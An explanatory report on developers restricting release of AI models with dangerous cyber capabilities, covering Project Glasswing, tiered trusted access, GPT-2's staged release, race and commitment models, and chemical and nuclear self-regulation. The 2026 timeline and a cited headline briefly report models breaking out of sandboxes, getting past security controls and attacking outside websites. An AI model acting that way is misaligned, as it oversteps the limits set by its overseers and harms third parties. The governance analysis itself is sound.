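# Restricted Release of Dangerous AI Capabilities: Self-Governance by Developers and the Case for Government Mandates

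## What restricted-access release is and where it came from

Restricted-access release means making an AI model, or its full abilities, available only to users the developer has approved. Developers use it for models with dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if misused, such as writing working attacks on widely used software. The aim is to give defenders time to use a new ability for protection before attackers have something similar. The practice is most developed in cybersecurity, with some use in biology, and developers have mostly adopted it without being legally required to.

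The best-known case dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published test results for its new language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company concluded that this ability would speed up attacks if everyone had it. It therefore offered the model to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

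The scheme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organisations. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners send requests to the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but do not receive the model itself. When Anthropic later added partners, it looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

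The programmer Willison (2026) wrote the same day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that he thought the caution was justified, although calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. One of his reasons was that people outside Anthropic had begun to describe the same change. For example, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated bug reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to real.

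### Terms from software security

Mythos Preview found a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, that had been in the free operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anyone could crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a couple of malformed pieces of data. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability, in this case a short program that sends the malformed data. Anthropic told the maintainers, and they issued a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Willison matched the bug to an update of 25 March 2026, which adds a check to code from around 1999. Anthropic described the bug publicly on 7 April. Security researchers call this sequence coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it after a fix or a set period. A patch protects only the machines where it is installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability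 that the maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills. Anthropic gave its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it produced two. In a rerun of the test, Mythos Preview produced 181, according to figures Willison quotes. Exploits are dual-use, meaning they serve both defense and attack. A defender may need one to prove that a flaw is real or that a patch has fixed it, but the same code will also break into someone else's machine. A developer therefore cannot remove only the harmful uses of this ability, and has to consider who is using it and on what systems.

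### The range of release choices

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described six levels of access, from a system only its developer can use to one anyone can download in full. Solaiman treats the choice between approved users and the general public as separate from the technical form of access. For dangerous capabilities, these two decisions combine into five main options.

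| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Everything, unless someone steals or leaks the model |
| Partners only | Organisations that the developer picks | Who has access and for what purpose; it can monitor use and withdraw access |
| Tiers | Everyone at the basic level, verified users above it | How strict the safeguards are for each group; it can monitor use and withdraw access |
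| General release with safeguards | Any customer | Refusals, monitoring and account bans, but little selection of users in advance |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing: it cannot monitor, alter or recall the copies |

Developers give up the most control in the last row, where they release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the file stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still change the rules after a mistake. Solaiman considers approval schemes for downloadable models unreliable because recipients can pass the files on. In 2022, Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

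OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which checks users' identity and purpose and then loosens safeguards for them, shows how tiers work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access. When an ordinary user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability in a common web framework, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help. A verified defender who asks for the same thing gets the exploit and a test server to try it on. If that defender then asks to run the exploit against a live internet address, GPT-5.5 declines. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger checks, will do it. OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names the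 EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users.

One model can also occupy two rows of the table. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* explains that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, of November 2026, share an underlying model. Any customer can buy Fable, which uses separate filters, called classifiers, to screen requests. When the classifiers block a request for an exploit or for most kinds of biology research, an older model answers instead. Organisations that want the less restricted version apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for the life sciences. Anthropic held back a whole model in April, but by November it was holding back a set of abilities within a model on general sale.

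A restriction can come from self-governance or from a mandate. Self-governance means that a developer sets and enforces its own rules with no legal duty to do so. A mandate is a legally binding duty, such as compulsory testing, an audit, a licence or a bar on release. The two may look identical to a customer without access, but they differ in who can lift the restriction. Anthropic could reverse its own decision of April 2026 at any time, but when a US government directive restricted its next models in June, it had to wait for the government to lift the restriction. A developer's promise is a credible commitment only if outsiders have reason to expect the developer to keep it even when doing so is against its interests.

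### GPT-2 and staged release

A precedent for the practice is GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, and it could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would withhold the full model, its training data and its training code, and publish only a paper and a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and automated spam. One signatory was Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what should follow.

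OpenAI then published the model in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists them by number of parameters, or weights, as 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions under a legal agreement, an early form of partner access. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, and OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output,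 which OpenAI judged too low to rely on alone.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous, and without a comparison case there is no way to tell which. The evidence was also limited, because Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and acknowledged that they could not see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing. There is clearer evidence of imitation. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before the full version came out. Several of those developers also followed OpenAI's caution, including the Allen Institute for AI, which released its own text generator in stages.

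Critics at the time thought the restricted release was misguided. In the online AI magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for publication, and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable path for the field. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because testers picked by a developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic's description of Glasswing includes no such board.

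Mythos Preview immediately drew comparisons with GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI had acted out of general precaution because it did not know what it had built, while Anthropic was responding to a specific danger. That seems right, and it is the main reason to treat GPT-2 as a precedent for restricting release but not for how dangerous the model was. His claim that no model since GPT-2 had started out closed to the public is too strong, because Solaiman lists DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen as fully closed.

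### Structured access and safety frameworks

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, supplied the theory behind hosted restriction. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that a model is both information, as a file people can copy, and a tool people can use. Developers worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to withhold. Shevlane argues that this question has no good answer for dual-use technology, because a user who knows enough to do the beneficial things usually knows enough to do the harmful ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the code that produces its replies. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code and could use the full model. Developers also cannot take back published information once it spreads.

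Shevlane's alternative was to let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. This relies on two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what, either through the model itself, which can refuse requests, or through procedures around it, such as having staff vet applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access over the internet from 2020. He excluded GPT-2 because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at dangerous tasks, and because anyone who had downloaded them could modify them.

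Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He answered that open publication lets people use a model but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments could set legally binding rules for access. Later proposals kept structured access and ranked users by priority. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlined differential access, which shapes who can use a capability so that defenders gain more than attackers. Makers of operating systems and security products would get full access with minimal safeguards, other trusted defenders would get reduced safeguards, and everyone else would get the ordinary product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) added a limit on capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however carefully they control access.

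Meanwhile, developers had begun to set out in advance what would make them restrict a model. They did this in safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which capabilities trigger which protections. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In principle, outsiders can compare a company's actions with its framework, which they could not do for OpenAI's improvised decision in 2019.

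However, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by then in its third version, did not require the company to hold Mythos back, according to a footnote in the model's system card. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks under that policy to be low. In the leading example of restricted release, then, a company went further than its own rules required. That speaks well of its caution in April 2026, but outsiders had no published rule for predicting the decision or for telling when the restriction should end.

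### Events of 2026

- 24 February: Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff, after a 24-hour internal review.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and withheld Mythos Preview from general release.
- 7 May: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.
- 2 June: President Trump issued an executive order that planned a voluntary federal review of new models, lasting up to 30 days, as reported by O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
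- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Mythos 5 to approved users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
- 12 June: A US directive barred foreign nationals from both models, three days after the launch by the count in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, and Anthropic took them offline.
- 26 June: The government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration approved, O'Brien reported.
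- 1 July: Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide, as noted in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
- Summer: OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.
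- August: The Chinese developer Z.AI warned organisations of flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3, Ding and Anderson reported.
- 11 August: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users only, and new "Blue" and "Red" access tiers made the news in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.
- 30 September: Google kept its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
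- October: China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, Ding and Anderson reported.
- November: Tencent released a model with reduced offensive abilities, and Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had kept back the weights of its latest Qwen model.
- November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations, Help Net Security reported.
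- November: California sued OpenAI, which then named four outside evaluators of its models, as told in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- November: *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) appeared, a statistical study of Glasswing's effects.
- 1 December: NVIDIA published tools for testing and reducing the risks of AI models, open-weight ones included, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

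## What theory says about when voluntary restraint holds

Developers know about a dangerous capability before anyone else. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also change the rules within days and apply different rules to different users, as OpenAI does with its access tiers. A law would have to describe such cases before the models exist.

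Regulators start with less information than developers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a regulator that cannot tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax, and that a company that dislikes one country's rules can usually move to another. Law is also slow. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean-energy projects. He thinks companies should try out safety practices voluntarily first, so that lawmakers can see which ones work.

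These are good reasons to think developers can restrict a model well, but they don't show that developers will keep doing so once it becomes expensive. Developers can act early because they know more about their models than outsiders do, which also makes it hard for anyone else to check on them.

### Choosing who gets access first

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal for differential access, sets out a detailed plan for restricting a model in a way that favours defenders. It objects that developers currently ask how people could misuse an ability, but rarely ask which defenders could safely use it. Attackers may get a similar ability anyway, by using open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, stealing a model or building their own. If defenders have been refused it in the meantime, they are worse off than before, which the proposal calls an "offensive overhang".

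It describes three approaches, which shade into one another:

- Promote Access, for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available and may subsidise defenders or help them adopt it.
- Manage Access, for the middle of the range. Users pass identity checks and get different permissions depending on who they are.
- Deny by Default, for abilities that would, for example, give a small criminal group the power of a national intelligence service. Only a few defenders get access. Others can still benefit indirectly, because the model's owner can attack a client's network as a test and report the weaknesses without letting the client touch the model.

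To choose between them, a developer first rates its model on a scale from 0 to 6, based on one that the UK AI Security Institute uses. Level 3 matches the ability of a professional with three to ten years of experience, and level 6 matches that of a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer then sets a specific goal, because a broad one such as "fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves a long list of possible partners. Narrowing the goal to code that people are still writing shortens the list to programmers and the platforms they use.

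Finally, the developer judges each candidate on maturity (whether it can keep the tool secure and use it well) and criticality (how much else depends on the candidate). Organisations that score high on both, such as Apple, Microsoft and Linux, come first. All three were represented at the launch of Project Glasswing. Power and water companies are also a priority, but many would need help to use the model at all. Independent security researchers come next because they can find flaws in widely used software.

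The plan acknowledges several limits. It uses capability as a stand-in for risk because nobody has worked out in enough detail which AI-enabled attacks are the most likely or the most damaging. Attackers might respond by hacking the chosen defenders. Small organisations and independent researchers could lose out, and favouring some companies over their competitors may raise antitrust problems. Ordinary precautions such as multi-factor authentication will sometimes do more good than any AI model. These schemes can also be costly for the developer, which leaves open why a developer would keep paying for them.

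### What a promise has to outweigh

Suppose a developer has promised to restrict a model, and call the profit it gives up by doing so R. General release would also cause some harm that the developer itself would bear, such as lawsuits or attacks on its own systems. Call that D. If the developer breaks its promise, outsiders find out with probability q and impose a penalty S, which could be a fine or lost customers. A developer that considers only its own interests restrains itself if

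D + qS > R

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R = 100, D = 30 and S = 200. The developer keeps its promise only if 30 + 200q is more than 100, so outsiders need a better than 35% chance (q) of noticing a breach. If the penalty S were below 70, even certain detection would not be enough. R grows with every month of lost sales, so a promise to hold a model back for two months is much easier to believe than an indefinite one.

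A developer that has made no promise faces no penalty for breaking one, so it will hold back only if D is greater than R. Anthropic was close to this position in April 2026, since its safety framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. It withheld the model anyway, so either it expected to bear much of the harm, or it gave up little profit, or it cared about something besides profit. A wish not to hurt people, for example, has the same effect as a larger D. Askell and colleagues take such motives seriously. They analyse companies as pure profit-seekers to study the worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can make them behave accordingly.

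Without such motives, D is probably small. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be neither the developer nor its customers, and it may be hard to show whose model the attacker used. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so they will not reliably pay more for a safer one. And a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it will give too little weight to the largest disasters. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not compete by cutting safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. If so, some of the restraint that looks voluntary in those industries depends on law.

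R is also uncertain. Being first is not always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues accept this and say they study the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

### How competition weakens restraint

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and being first is worth a great deal. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster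 at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting someone else win. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two balance when

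s = μ/(en)

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. At this point no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

When enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (μ) both equal 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Raising μ also lowers the risk, because teams then gain less from cutting corners.

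The risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team case at full enmity, it goes from 50% to 67%. A leader with a big lead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind takes few precautions, and close races are common enough to raise the average risk.

Restricted release differs from this race because every developer that builds a model able to write exploits makes its own decision about release, whereas only the winner's precautions matter in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by groups that dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes will never build a leading model, but a handful of capable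 developers is enough to cause the problem. If five developers each have an 80% chance of holding a model back, and they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them releases it.

So the least cautious developer that has the capability decides whether it becomes widely available, and the others can only decide how much earlier defenders get it. That head start can still be very valuable, depending on how quickly rivals catch up. But the prospect of a rival's release weakens each developer's reason for restraint. In the illustration above, suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival releases a similar model anyway. Holding back then prevents only half the expected harm, so D falls from 30 to 15 and q must exceed 0.425 instead of 0.35. If the rival is certain to release, q must exceed 0.5. Customers may also leave for the rival, which raises R. If R is 120 and D is 15,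 q must exceed 0.525.

People may respond to rivals even more strongly than their payoffs justify. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain unsafe play, which also came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Company boards may react less strongly to rivals than the participants did, but they also face pressure from investors.

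The race between developers is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description. It argues that racing is not in a participant's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be overestimated and racing makes opponents more likely to race. This argument is most convincing for disasters that would hit the developer as hard as everyone else. It is weaker for cyberattacks on other people's computers, which would do the developer little harm.

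### When rivals can hold each other back

Competitors sometimes do manage to cooperate. Askell and colleagues name five things that make it more likely:

- they trust each other
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company that cooperates alone does not lose much
- a company that cheats does not gain much
- everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates

They add that developers can cooperate on safety without competing less on anything else. Partner access fits this list fairly well, because a developer that can still sell to approved organisations loses less if its rivals do not restrict release too.

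In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze when such cooperation can last without a government. They model the speed of development, not release, but the choice is similar because each firm gives up profit to avoid a danger and worries that its rival will not. Two firms each choose a speed, from a complete pause to the maximum. Safety knowledge grows at a constant rate g, expressed as a fraction of that maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

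The result depends on the disaster risk, averaged into a single rate:

| Disaster rate | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race; lasting restraint is not stable |
| Between the two limits | Racing and restraint are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint is stable, and all-out racing is not |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example at 0.9, in the middle range. If its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make racing the better choice. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

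Fudenberg and Koh then consider secrecy. If a firm can develop at full speed for some time before its rival sees the results, it builds a lead that the rival may never close. In the middle range, restraint therefore lasts only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. Below the lower limit, openness doesn't help, because each firm prefers to race even when it can see everything.

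This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information was dangerous. But their teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other, so all a team learns is how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can retaliate, and information lets them catch a cheat early. Real developers are more like these firms. The contrast is still a reason to be careful about what outsiders publish, because a ranking of who is nearly ahead may encourage a race, whereas evidence that a company is keeping its promises supports restraint.

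The model's assumption that a disaster puts both firms out of business matters more for restricted release. If criminals used an AI system to shut down hospitals, its developer would probably stay in business. The developer would therefore see little risk to itself, and in the model, firms race when risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society. Making firms liable for those losses should have a similar effect.

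### Voluntary promises with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled promises to develop AI safely. They built on the race model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development costs more. A safe team moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves faster, here at 1.5, but may lose everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whoever is doing best.

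When the prize for finishing is large and near, the need for intervention depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33%, two unsafe teams do better on average than two safe ones, because the extra speed is worth the risk. Above 78%, teams end up choosing safety without outside pressure. Only the range in between calls for intervention, because both teams would be better off safe but unsafe development spreads anyway. However, a regulator may not know which range it is dealing with, and punishing all risk-taking would also suppress the useful kind.

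Han and colleagues therefore let teams in their model choose whether to promise each other to develop safely before they start. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment. A team that promises and then cheats is slowed down, either by an outside institution or by the other team, which sets itself back somewhat by punishing. Unsafe development becomes rarer when the danger is in the middle range, and teams still take risks when it is low. But if punishing sets the punisher back as much as the cheat, some teams make the promise and break it.

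This result does not carry over easily to the safety policies that AI companies publish. In the model, teams choose whether to join, but their promise is then binding, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce it. A company can rewrite its own published policy whenever it likes. The risk in the model also falls only on the team that takes it, so an honest refusal harms nobody else, whereas a developer that refuses to restrict a dangerous AI model puts everyone at risk. Refusal brings no advantage in the middle range partly because teams willing to promise drop their own precautions when the other side refuses. Among real developers, that would mean responding to one dangerous release with another.

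Wildeford argues that companies have a strong incentive to keep voluntary commitments because they know that backsliding could bring public anger and government action. If he is right, self-regulation works best when the government could plausibly replace it with rules of its own. The threat of government action raises S in the inequality, but only while governments and the public are paying attention, as Wildeford says. A government that has ruled out new rules removes much of the threat. His argument is based on incentives rather than measured results, so the record of other industries is a better test of it.

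He also describes how some companies' promises could bind others. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies normally do. If most developers restrict models that can write exploits, a developer that releases such a model freely could find it harder to defend itself in court, even if it never promised anything. That would raise D for the least cautious developer, where it is most needed. But Wildeford doubts that custom can become law quickly enough to keep up with AI, and he expects voluntary commitments will eventually have to become binding rules.

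### Six conditions for a credible promise

These models simplify a great deal, and none was built for restricted release. But together with the differential-access proposal, they suggest what to look for when deciding whether to believe a developer.

1. The promise is precise. Outsiders can only penalise a breach they can recognise, and nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "act responsibly". A useful promise names the capability that triggers the restriction, who will get access, and what would end the restriction.

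2. Outsiders can verify it. This is q in the inequality. Someone who does not depend on the developer needs to see the test results and the access decisions, and to see them early enough to do something about a breach.

3. Breaking it is costly. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gap between R and D, and larger if detection is uncertain. Because q and S are multiplied, an audit with no consequences adds nothing to the incentive, and neither does a heavy fine for a breach that nobody can detect.

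4. It covers every developer with the capability, including foreign companies and those that publish open weights. A single developer can do very little about this condition, however sincere it is.

5. It survives competition. A company that is well ahead gives up little by waiting, so its restraint at that stage is weak evidence. The real test comes when a rival launches something similar and customers begin to leave. A promise that lapses as soon as a competitor moves may be sensible business, but it offers no protection in the situation where people would most want it.

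6. Decisions about access are fair. The race models have nothing to say about this, because they contain no users. But a developer that chooses which defenders get a powerful tool is also choosing which ones stay exposed, and it may be tempted to favour its best customers or shut out its competitors. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make that harder. They would also help to show that the restriction exists for safety, and is not simply a way of selling a scarce product to large companies.

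## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Companies in other industries have been promising restraint for decades, so the six conditions can be checked against their record. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, DNA synthesis companies and software vendors all faced a problem similar to that of AI developers, in that each company bore the burden of its own restraint while much of the benefit went to other people.

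### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between careful and careless companies, so large companies had reason to want the whole industry to improve. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

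The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not how far they should cut pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outside check was required. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one board member described the approach as gentle, with no threat of punishment behind it.

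King and Lenox tested whether this worked by using the emissions reports that US law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the type of chemicals it made:

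relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants that year. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers beforehand, and they then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Membership had no significant effect in a stricter test that accounted for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left after 1990, which limited the test's ability to detect an effect. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

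The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined. They also describe how a poor performer could cite its membership after an accident as proof that it had followed normal practice. This complicates Wildeford's hope that industry custom will make careless AI developers easier to sue, because a weak custom can also give them a defence.

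King and Lenox attribute the disappointing results to the lack of sanctions. However, no member was subject to sanctions, so their data cannot separate that cause from others, such as the vagueness of the codes.

Members' plants produced about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants from 1988 to 2001, according to estimates that try to correct for which companies chose to join. But similar estimates suggest that members had fewer accidents, by 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI misuse is closer to pollution, because it would mostly harm outsiders.

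An industry representative responded to the criticism in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

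These results are discouraging for anyone who expects outside audits to be enough for AI, though they don't prove that certification did nothing. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure without learning whether the procedure reduces harm. AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness where they commit a company to a process, such as a review before release, but let the company decide what result is good enough. AI also lacks anything like the compulsory emissions reports that made King and Lenox's study possible.

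### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators expected the public and the government to hold one company's accident against all of them, a position Rees describes in the title of his standard account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

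The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and gave the most detailed description of its methods. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 U.S. nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a site's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two on writing and review. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other operators. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected.

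INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and read out every grade. Between 10% and 15% of sites got a 3 or a 4, and an executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, it named only the sites with the top grade.

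Poor grades also cost operators money, because their shared insurer could see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. Reddy, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, points to a further incentive in the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, which requires every operator to contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

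INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO kept its grades from the public, but met with the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had not been enough, but the NRC had the power to act on the problems INPO found.

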